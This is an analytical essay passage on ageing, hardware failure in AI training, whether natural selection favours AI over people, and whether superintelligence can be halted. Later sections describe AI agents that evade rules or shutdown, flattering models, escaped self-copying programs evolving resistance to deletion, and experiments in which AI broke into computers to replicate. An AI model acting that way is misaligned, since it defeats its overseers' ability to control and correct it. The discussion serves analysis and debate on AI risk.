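Measurements of how much energy animals use conflict with the essay's claim about size. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* describes how Max Kleiber showed in 1933 that the resting energy use of mammals and birds rises with roughly the three-quarter power of body mass. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per gram. Some data fit a power of two-thirds better, according to *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, which would lower the figure per gram to about a twentieth. *Ecology's Big, Hot Idea* notes that a mouse has to eat about half its body weight every day, and a person about 2 per cent.

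These figures cover everything a resting body does, so the energy used for maintenance alone could in principle still grow faster than body mass, but only over a limited range of body sizes. Suppose maintenance grew with the 1.1 power of mass while the total grew with the three-quarter power. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another would then spend 25 times as large a share of its energy on maintenance. If the small animal spent more than 4 per cent of its energy on maintenance, the large one could not exist, because it would need more energy for maintenance than it used in total.

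The essay may be right that keeping a body in good repair for a very long time takes a lot of resources. This claim is about lifespan rather than size, and it is much closer to what biologists believe.

### Why evolution lets bodies decay

Most wild animals die before old age can kill them. If predators, accidents and disease kill a tenth of adults every year, whatever their age, about 35 per cent of adults survive for ten years but only 0.5 per cent for fifty. A mutation that causes harm only after fifty years of adulthood therefore affects about one carrier in 200, and natural selection hardly acts against it.

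*Horizons in the evolution of aging* (Flatt and Partridge, 2018) reviews the theories built on this idea. Peter Medawar argued in 1952 that harmful mutations accumulate if they act only late in life. An example is the mutation behind Huntington's disease, which typically appears at around 35, after many carriers have had children. Medawar and George Williams also proposed that selection can favour a gene that helps the young and harms the old. One possible case is the mechanism that stops damaged cells from dividing. It protects against cancer, but the stalled cells build up with age and inflame the tissue around them. In 1966 W. D. Hamilton worked out mathematically how the strength of selection depends on age.

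The biologist Thomas Kirkwood added an argument about energy, known as the disposable soma theory (the soma is the body apart from its eggs or sperm). The Royal Society of Biology's *The sense behind senescence* explains that there is no particular reason why a body could not last indefinitely, but energy spent on repair cannot go to reproduction. An animal with a one-in-ten chance of being eaten each year would gain almost nothing from a body that could last a thousand years.

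Experiments support much of this. Fruit fly populations exposed to high adult death rates evolved to age faster than those exposed to low rates. But in guppies and one species of worm, greater danger led to longer lives, apparently because it selected for animals in better condition.

Minsky's account of evolution was less reliable. He suggested that selection might favour the death of parents because their offspring then don't have to compete with them. His example was an octopus that starves itself after spawning but lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Bilinski, Bylak and Zadrag-Tecza (2016) take an unorthodox view of ageing in other respects in *Principles of alternative gerontology*, but they note that biologists have generally rejected the idea of a purposeful ageing programme. They would not count a sudden death after breeding as ageing.

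Bilinski and colleagues also show that wear and ageing are different. Birds replace worn feathers by moulting, but insects cannot renew frayed wings. A rat's front teeth keep growing throughout its life, while people get only two sets of teeth. All these parts wear out, but the wear causes lasting decline only in animals that can't renew them.

Minsky thought animals could not evolve a computer's system of backups and checks because perfect error correction would stop the mutations a species needs to adapt. But a body could repair its muscles and nerves without correcting the genes in its eggs or sperm. The disposable soma theory offers a better explanation, that such a system would rarely benefit an animal enough to justify the resources it used.

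If these theories are right, people age because better bodily maintenance did little to help their ancestors pass on their genes, not because biological bodies are incapable of it. *How and why does aging occur?* more cautiously argues that natural selection can slow the degradation of cells but never completely stop it.

### How the risk of death grows

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the death rate of adults rises exponentially with age:

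*m(t) ≈ α × e^(βt)*

Here *m* is the yearly death rate at age *t*, α sets its level, and β sets how fast it rises. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives a doubling time of about eight years. At that rate, the yearly risk of death doubles five times between the ages of 30 and 70, a 32-fold rise.

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the formula to American men between 2010 and 2019, with α at 0.000058 and β at 0.085. The fit works from about age 40 and implies a yearly death rate of about 0.17 per cent at 40 and 5.2 per cent at 80. A 40-year-old man therefore has an even chance of reaching about 82, whereas he would have an even chance of living for another 400 years if his risk of death stayed the same.

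Gompertz's formula has exceptions, so it is not a law of nature in the way the second law of thermodynamics is. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes how researchers came to recognise other patterns of mortality, in other species and among very old people. Hydra, whose death rate stays flat with age, are one exception.

### Machines decay too

The hardware that runs AI often breaks down. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on as many as 16,384 chips at a time, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 per cent of them.

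Larger clusters fail more often. *MCCL* (2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's production data that a cluster of this size would suffer some kind of failure every 18 minutes. Newer chips are not always more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which NVIDIA's H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

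Some faults corrupt a calculation without stopping it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring values out of the two trillion in a model suddenly became enormous, and engineers had to find the machine responsible. Salpekar and colleagues report that such investigations took from several hours to several days.

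Yet Meta spent more than 90 per cent of its Llama 3 training time on useful work, and the run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. *MoFa* (2025) explains the basic method. The system regularly saves the state of the run as a checkpoint. When something breaks, it isolates the fault, loads the last checkpoint and continues.

At 100,000 chips this method becomes wasteful. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that can leave 8 minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. They therefore divided the cluster into groups that can each train the model. If a chip fails, only its own group restarts, and it copies the current state of the model from the groups that kept working. This raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

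Machines therefore decay too. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* notes that networks of unreliable, interdependent parts age in characteristic ways, whether living or engineered, and that renewal and repair are the usual remedy. A training cluster, unlike a person, can have any part replaced, including the part that holds what the system has learned.

### How long can a backup last?

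Suppose a developer keeps three copies of a model's weights, each with a 5 per cent chance of being lost in any year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the developer replaces missing copies at the end of every year, the model has about an 88 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

This result depends on somebody replacing the copies. If nobody does, there is a 79 per cent chance that all three will be gone within fifty years.

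It also depends on the copies being lost independently of one another. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a single event that destroys every copy. The yearly risk of total loss is then about 1.01 per cent, 81 times as high as before, and the chance of lasting a thousand years falls to about one in 26,000. More copies would hardly help if the same event could destroy them too. That event could be a war, a flaw in software that all the storage sites use, or the owner deleting the model. Copying can also spread damage, for instance when a corrupted version overwrites the good ones.

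### What is lost when a brain dies

Life also has backups, but only of genes. Billions of people carry nearly the same genome, so one person's death removes very little of it. What that person learned in seventy years, however, exists in a single copy. When an experienced engineer dies, colleagues still have the drawings but lose much of the judgement behind them, and the engineer's successor had to start learning from birth.

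A model's knowledge can outlast its hardware, because its developer can move the weights to new chips when the old ones fail, or restore the model after years in storage. This is the real difference between artificial and biological minds, not the durability of silicon. The difference would disappear if engineers switched to Hinton's "mortal" hardware, in which the knowledge is lost when the chip fails.

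So far, AI companies have relied on this durability less than one might expect. They replace their leading models every few months, and much of what carries over is training data, code and research methods. In that respect, AI has advanced much as human knowledge does, through records that outlast the people or models that produced them.

#### Culture

Long before computers existed, people found ways to pass on what they knew before they died. Minsky himself thought that humans may live as long as they do because children need to learn from their parents and grandparents. Writing let people pass knowledge on to strangers too. Bernhard Riemann died in 1866, seven years after he published his hypothesis, and mathematicians could work on it for the next 160 years because he had written it down.

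Culture is better at preserving results than skills. A reader can learn a theorem from a dead mathematician's paper, but not the mathematician's sense of which problems were worth trying. Culture therefore greatly reduces how much knowledge and skill is lost when someone dies, but does not prevent the loss entirely.

Some of the people Minsky polled thought death was useful because the young are needed to weed out the worn-out ideas of the old. Minsky found this concern sounder than most but was not persuaded. He feared that people were approaching their intellectual limits, in which case a new generation would be no better able to go further. The concern about old ideas also applies to machines, since an exact copy of a model preserves its mistakes along with its skills. Developers can correct or replace a model, but they have to decide to do so, whereas death removes people without anyone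 deciding it.

#### Life's long record and machines' dependence on people

Life has lasted for about four billion years without any individual organism needing to survive for more than a tiny part of that time. Electronic computers have existed for about eighty years. Living things repair themselves and reproduce using sunlight, food and common chemicals, without needing anyone to run a factory.

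This record shows that life can persist for a very long time even though individual organisms die. It is weaker evidence about human minds, because it is a record of life as a whole, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Bacteria could easily outlast both people and computers. Computers are too new for us to have much evidence about how long they could last, so their short history doesn't show that they are fragile.

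The stronger point against machines is that they need a lot of upkeep. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If these rates applied to every machine in a data centre and nobody repaired or replaced any of them, 30 per cent would still work after five years at the lower rate and 5 per cent at the higher one.

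Data centres also need a power grid that can cope with sudden changes in their demand. When the chips training Llama 3 paused or restarted together, their power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant. If people disappeared tomorrow, the weights of today's models might survive on disks for some time, but the models would soon stop running. AI cannot outlive the human economy until robots can mine, make chips and maintain power stations.

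### Could people slow ageing?

If ageing results from limited investment in repair, medicine may be able to supply some of the missing repair. Flatt and Partridge report that human life expectancy has risen by about 2.5 years per decade over roughly two centuries, thanks to better food, hygiene and medical care. Researchers have also slowed ageing itself in laboratory animals. Eating less, without malnutrition, extends life in many species, as do mutations that reduce activity in the signalling network that cells use to respond to nutrients. Rapamycin, a drug already licensed for other uses, acts on part of this network and lengthens the lives of mice.

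Nobody has shown that any of these treatments extends human life by a similar proportion. Healthy life expectancy has risen less than total life expectancy, so some of the added years have been spent in illness. Minsky believed that human lifespans end sharply near 115 and that biology could not change this. Flatt and Partridge think it is unclear when any limit will appear.

Gompertz's formula shows why slowing ageing would matter more than treating its effects. A treatment that halved the risk of death at every age would add only about eight years of life, because the risk doubles every eight years and people would face the same risks eight years later. If a treatment instead made the risk double every 16 years from age 40, half of American men aged 40 could expect to reach about 108, rather than about 82.

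That would be a huge change for people, and it might give a scientist another 25 years of work, but it would not let anybody copy what the scientist knows. Even someone who never aged would eventually have a fatal accident, and there would be no saved copy to restore. Closing the gap completely would require something like Minsky's replacement brain or a brain emulation, and by then it would be hard to say whether the mind was still biological.

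### Capability or survival?

Mortality holds people back mainly by limiting how long each of them can learn. Someone who reaches the frontier of a field at 30 and retires at 70 has forty years to contribute, and nobody can resume that career where it stopped. A digital system could keep adding to the same body of skill if its developers solve continual learning. This is an advantage in work that takes longer than a lifetime to master, but it has played little part in AI's success so far. Speed and the ability to run many copies at once matter far more at present, and machines would have both even if every model stopped working after a year.

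An individual program with well-kept backups could outlast any person by centuries, but a population can survive for as long as it replaces the members it loses. Humanity has survived this way even though every person dies. A population of machines that never aged could still disappear in one disaster or through a lack of spare parts.

The argument from mortality supports the claim that machines could outperform people at some kinds of work, but it gives little reason to expect that machines will replace people. A longer life does not guarantee success even in competition among living things. For example, hydra barely age, but they have not crowded out the many animals that do.

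## Does evolution favour machines over living things?

Whether one kind of thing crowds out another depends on how well it spreads, and ageing is only a small part of that. Some writers believe evolution was always going to lead to machines overtaking living things. Others make the narrower claim that natural selection will act on AI systems from now on and favour those that spread at people's expense.

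### AI as the next stage of life

Hans Moravec gave a well-known version of the broader claim in *Mind Children*. People already pass on much of what they know and do through culture rather than genes, but culture still depends on human brains. Moravec argued that machines able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves would remove that dependence. They could pass knowledge directly to the next generation of machines, and would outcompete DNA.

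Dick (2003), an astronomer and historian of science, applied similar reasoning to the whole universe in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He argued that the oldest civilisations could be billions of years old, that a technological civilisation probably lasts much longer than a century, and that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution. He also proposed an "intelligence principle", under which improving knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, so a civilisation that can improve its intelligence will do so. If he is right, most intelligence in the universe may already be artificial.

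Dick conceded that his estimates of how long civilisations last lack "the certainty of rigorous deduction". Ours is the only civilisation anyone has observed, and it has not yet done what the principle predicts. The principle also goes further than Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, under which people may obtain a capability and not use it.

The TechTalks essay describes the history of life as a series of improvements in information storage. DNA was more stable than RNA, many-celled bodies could process more information than single cells, and nervous systems and culture followed. The essay claims that each step improved the fidelity, capacity or lifespan of stored information, and that AI is the next step. It concludes that once a species could build AI, the move from biological to synthetic carriers of information became "virtually certain".

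The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a similar history. As Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, they argued that a small number of major events shaped the evolution of complexity, partly by changing how life stores and transmits information. But a list of past events doesn't show that another must follow, and most of these changes added to what was already there. Cells with DNA still use RNA to make proteins, single-celled organisms still vastly outnumber animals, and culture still depends on brains. The earliest change is the best example of replacement, because if life began with RNA alone, DNA-based cells have since displaced that form of life almost everywhere. Rainey expects the move to machines to extend life rather than replace it, which fits most of this record better than Moravec's version.

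### Does evolution head towards intelligence?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued, most fully in *Full House* (1996), that evolution has no general tendency towards complexity or intelligence. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering at random beside a wall. On average the drunk moves away from the wall, but only because it blocks him on one side.

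If many drunks start at the wall and each takes 10,000 random steps, they end up about 80 steps away on average. A few get more than 300 steps away, but the most likely place to find one is still close to the wall. Bacteria are like the drunks near the wall, and after nearly four billion years they remain the most common form of life. The lineage that led to people is one of the few that wandered far.

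Gould's argument defeats the claim that evolution itself was heading for AI. It has less force against Dick, because engineers, unlike mutations, can aim at intelligence. But Dick distinguishes two models of cultural evolution. In the "Spencerian" model, societies progress through set stages from lower to higher, and he reports that most social scientists find this too simplistic. In the Darwinian model, culture evolves in no particular direction. If that model is right, the intelligence principle needs other support. The obvious candidate is that people now pay a great deal for more intelligent machines, but that could change.

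### What natural selection requires

Natural selection could still favour machines over people in present conditions, even if evolution has no overall direction. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case for this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. None of these mentions genes or cells. Neither does the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes over one generation:

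*w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)*

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term on the right measures selection, or how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies. The second measures how much the copies differ from their parents.

Suppose half of all AI agents bend the rules when it helps them and half never do. Users make three copies of each rule-bender and two of each strict agent. Selection alone then raises the share of rule-benders from 50 to 60 per cent. If developers then find one in three of the rule-benders' copies and retrain them to be strict, the first term (selection) is still 0.25, but the second (correction) is now −0.5. Dividing their sum by the average of 2.5 copies gives −0.1, so the share of rule-benders falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Correction can therefore outweigh selection if developers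 can tell which copies need correcting.

AI systems meet the three conditions to very different degrees:

| System | Does it meet the conditions? | What determines which variants spread? |
|---|---|---|
| One network during training | No, because an algorithm adjusts a single network | Nothing spreads |
| Successive commercial models | Partly, because developers reuse designs, data and code | Developers' and customers' choices |
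| Programs in an evolutionary search | Yes | A score that researchers choose |
| Self-copying programs in a digital world | Yes | Success at getting copied |

Hendrycks thinks commercial models meet all three conditions, since even a model trained from scratch inherits methods from earlier ones. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey disagrees. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he describes today's large models as "persistence without descent", because developers keep updating them but the models do not reproduce. The dispute is partly about definitions. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that natural selection can work on things that never reproduce. Whatever the process is called, its results depend on what makes a variant spread.

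The last row of the table describes Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on AI and evolution, that worlds like Tierra produce parasites, deception and arms races much like those in nature, although nobody programs them in.

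### A program that evolves better programs

Researchers also use evolution deliberately. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. It begins with one simple agent and repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
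2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on a test called SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains also carried over to a newer model, which scored 19 per cent with the original agent and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one.

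The archive was important. A system that kept only the latest version did less well, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. A system in which the original agent made all the changes also improved at first but soon levelled off, which is some evidence that the agents were getting better at improving themselves.

This is evolution by Lewontin's conditions, but the researchers chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the system could change neither. Each agent studied its own failures before it edited its code, so the mutations were not blind. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Something still has to score the results, and whoever chooses how they are scored greatly influences what evolves.

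### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, unintentionally does this when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Hendrycks says an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. A tractor can also be selfish under this definition, so the word is less alarming here than it sounds.

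His examples of how selection might work are more worrying. In each, a trait could become common without anyone wanting it. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more. An agent that its owner can easily switch off is less likely to survive than one the owner's business depends on. An agent that only seems useful may spread just as well as one that is.

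Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly, because AI generations are far shorter than human ones. He finds it alarming that some leading figures in technology regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, and accuses them of confusing evolution with progress. He points out that evolution gave people an appetite for sugar that now makes many of them ill, and that an endless arms race could be as bad for AI systems as for people. He proposes safer motives for AI agents, limits on their actions and institutions that reward cooperation. His prediction is conditional, because he accepts that enough global coordination could thwart natural selection.

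### Breeding or natural selection?

Boudry replies that AI development today is more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves. Companies, customers and regulators want helpful and obedient systems, and developers retrain models that misbehave. In Boudry's view, AI would evolve selfish drives only if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision.

Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions, thinks the comparison with breeding is too comforting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises on its own and people gradually lose control. They worry that the first could lead to the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their reasoning, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon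 emerge*, farmers breed animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape.

Boudry answers that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them harder to control. This shows that greater ability does not automatically make a program try to escape human control. But if training gives a bad goal to an agent that can plan a long project on the internet, that agent has many more ways to cause harm than a chess program, which only chooses moves on a board.

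A further objection is that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that this limits how well anyone can test for rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by outward traits and knew nothing about genes. That is true, but developers can release a million identical copies of a model in a day, which breeders could not do with a dog.

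Boudry also argues that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. This seems too strong. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to keep whatever produced the flattery, and the next model may inherit it, even if the first had no motive of its own to flatter.

#### If AI escaped

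Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, partly because imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Suppose that in each round, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies of an escaped program but only half of a resistant variety, which starts at one copy in a million. The survivors multiply between rounds. After four rounds, the resistant variety makes up about 86 per cent of the population. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

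Such a program would not have to be intelligent. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, bases a different theory of AI risk on this point. He argues that life developed agency, the capacity to act in its own interest, long before it developed intelligence. A bacterium extracts energy from its surroundings and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself, while today's AI pursues goals that people assign. Hossaini therefore fears superintelligence less than "biodigital agents", machines that seek energy and build their own replacements. He proposes engineering standards that would restrict machines from taking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to detect any that do.

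Hossaini calls an intelligence explosion "biologically implausible", but this does not follow, because people could direct AI systems to improve AI even if those systems had no drive to survive. His point about energy is stronger. An escaped copy of a leading model would still depend on chips and electricity that people supply, and people could cut these off much more easily than they could cut off a bacterium's food.

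It is unclear how close AI is to evolving on its own. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which models broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve. Natural selection could not act on exact copies until they began to differ in ways that they passed on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system can evolve. Without them, both sides can look at the same experiments and disagree about how near the danger is. Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

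### Does the faster type replace the slower one?

Suppose a new type starts at 1 per cent of a population and doubles every year, while its rival grows by 10 per cent a year. At first there is one member of the new type for every 99 rivals. This ratio rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.82, each year, so the time the new type takes to reach half the population is

*t = log 99 ÷ log(2 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 7.7 years*

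If the new type grows by 25 per cent a year and its rival by 20 per cent, the ratio of the new type to its rival rises by only about 4 per cent a year, and the new type takes about 113 years to reach half of the total. A real advantage can therefore take longer than a lifetime to matter.

The rival grows in both examples, roughly doubling in the first and increasing about 800-million-fold in the second. No real population could grow that much, so both types would eventually run out of room. The outcome would then depend on how much their needs overlap.

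Ecologists often describe competition between two types with the Lotka–Volterra equations. Suppose there is room for 100 of either type alone, and each individual takes up half as much of the other type's room as it does of its own. Both types then settle at about 67, however fast each grows. But if there is room for 1,000 of one type and only 100 of the other, with the same overlap, the larger population takes up 500 places in the smaller one's space, which holds only 100, so the smaller one dies out.

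Coexistence is common but not guaranteed. Bacteria still thrive after billions of years of competition with more complex life, partly because they can live on things that animals cannot use. Machines need no food or clean air, but they compete with people for electricity and land. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

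Boudry points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Computer viruses and the software that fights them have also been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe. He admits that our ancestors were one important exception, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction. A superintelligence might have a similar advantage over people. Boudry answers that escaped AI would also have to compete with AI that people control, but this competition would help protect people only if the controlled systems were about as capable as the escaped ones.

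### Merging instead of competing

Living things have sometimes joined together rather than displacing each other. Complex cells began when one microbe started living inside another. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a proposal by Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual in a similar way. People might provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

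For this to happen, selection would have to act on the combination of human and AI. Rainey imagines a society in which every child receives an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. Families would then pass on human–AI pairs, and the pairs that did best could become more common without anything entering human DNA.

The parts usually lose some of their independence in such mergers. The microbe that came to live inside another cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position even though they created AI, because selection does not depend on which partner came first. People would then lose control without going extinct.

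Mergers of this kind are rare. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years. That record is a poor guide to how fast people could cause one, since no earlier transition was planned. Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape it.

### Who selects the breeders?

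The comparison with breeding assumes that breeders are free to choose. Hendrycks argues that competition could take this freedom away, because companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI would lose to those that do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that once a developer releases a model's weights, many people can copy and alter the model for their own purposes.

Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and this produced variety rather than one dominant, selfish type. If criminals breed AI for fraud, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He also cites an argument that competition is pushing companies towards better-behaved models because customers want them.

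This deals with selection among models but not among companies. Even if each manager chooses carefully which AI to use, nobody chooses which companies survive. Rainey suggests that AI could strengthen this kind of selection. Businesses compete but do not normally reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy that system into new companies, which would resemble the old one much as offspring resemble a parent. Competition might then favour the human–AI businesses that copied themselves best, and those businesses would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions.

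What such selection favours still depends on the rules of the market. Suppose that agents willing to break the law raise a company's profits by 5 per cent. If the company also has a one-in-ten chance each year of a fine worth 60 per cent of its profits, law-breaking costs it 6 per cent on average, and honest companies grow faster. Law-breakers regain the advantage if they can move to a country that does not impose the fine.

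## Could people decide not to build superintelligence?

A company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Vinge thought such moves would defeat any ban on superintelligence. Defending that claim requires showing either that people won't choose to stop or that too few of them can make that choice together.

### The case that nobody can stop it

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, argued that stopping the development of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They reasoned that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of developers is growing quickly. OpenAI was trying to build superintelligence, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but their premises are plausible.

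A company whose AI could do nearly all intellectual work could sell it to almost every employer in the world, and an army could use it to break into an enemy's computers. Even a government that doesn't want superintelligence for its own sake has a reason to build it if it fears that a rival will.

If one team stops trying to build superintelligence, another may build it soon afterwards. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. However, the list includes only things that people did invent or discover, so it can't show how many possible inventions nobody made.

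Better algorithms also let smaller organisations build models that only the leaders could afford before. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today, and each year better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third of what it was. After five years, training a model with that ability would cost about $2 million. A ban might then have to bind thousands of organisations instead of the handful of companies it would have to bind now.

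### When do rivals race?

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The numbers show how much each country values each outcome.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone would not help, because A would race even if it knew B was holding back. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would help.

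Now suppose that racing carries a 50 per cent chance of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, that leaves both countries with nothing. This halves the expected value of every outcome in which either country races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0.5, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too. If B races, A still prefers to race. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely A thinks it is that B will hold back, and inspections can make a great deal of difference. If the chance of disaster is *q*, A should hold back when it thinks the chance that B will do so is greater than

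*(1 − q) ÷ 3q*

If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, A has to be only 33 per cent confident in B, but if it is 30 per cent, A has to be 78 per cent confident. At 25 per cent or below, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Which of the two versions applies depends partly on how dangerous each side believes racing to be. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50 per cent chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can. But such a view can prevent a race only if both sides hold it. If side A puts the risk at 50 per cent and side B puts it at 10 per cent, B will race regardless, and A will race too if it knows what B believes.

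The value of racing alone also depends on how much the winner gains and for how long. If the loser could copy the winner's system within weeks, racing alone might be worth less than 3 even without any risk of disaster. More players make restraint harder. Suppose one defector is enough to ruin an agreement and each rival has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it. The chance that all of them keep it is 39 per cent with nine rivals and 12 per cent with twenty.

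The tables also assume that a second racer adds no danger. If racing makes both countries so careless that the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, each gets only 0.4 from the race. A would then do better to hold back even if B raced. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made the related point in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that an ordinary arms race is a poor model if winning is likely to kill the winner.

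A country can also race to build a technology that its rival isn't trying to build. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the American project, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. The Allies didn't find good evidence of this until late 1944, and by then the American project was so far along that it continued anyway.

### Does technology leave people a choice?

Grace observed in her essay that many people who feared AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She mainly argued against the assumption that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Her counterexamples include human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Regulation, professional norms and public distaste held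 these technologies back without a world government.

Her list shows that societies often restrain useful technologies, but not that they do so wisely, since the vaccine ban may have led to many deaths. It is weaker evidence that they would restrain superintelligence, because a country that developed strep A vaccines while others held back would not have gained power over them.

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for Noema, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argued that calling superintelligence inevitable is a political act. In his view, it gives authority to the companies that offer to manage the danger, distracts people from the harm that AI already does, and makes them less likely to ask who should control AI or whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. This is a good explanation of why a developer might call superintelligence inevitable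 even if it weren't. But a belief can serve powerful interests and still be true, so O'Sullivan's argument is a reason to examine the claim rather than reject it.

Most historians of technology reject strong technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. One of the best-known case studies is *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 book about nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie found that the growth in accuracy, which looked like natural progress, depended on particular people who persuaded the armed forces to want it and pay for it. He also argued that trends such as Moore's law continue partly because engineers and investors expect them to and plan accordingly. AI investment works partly the same way, since each company spends heavily because it expects its rivals to.

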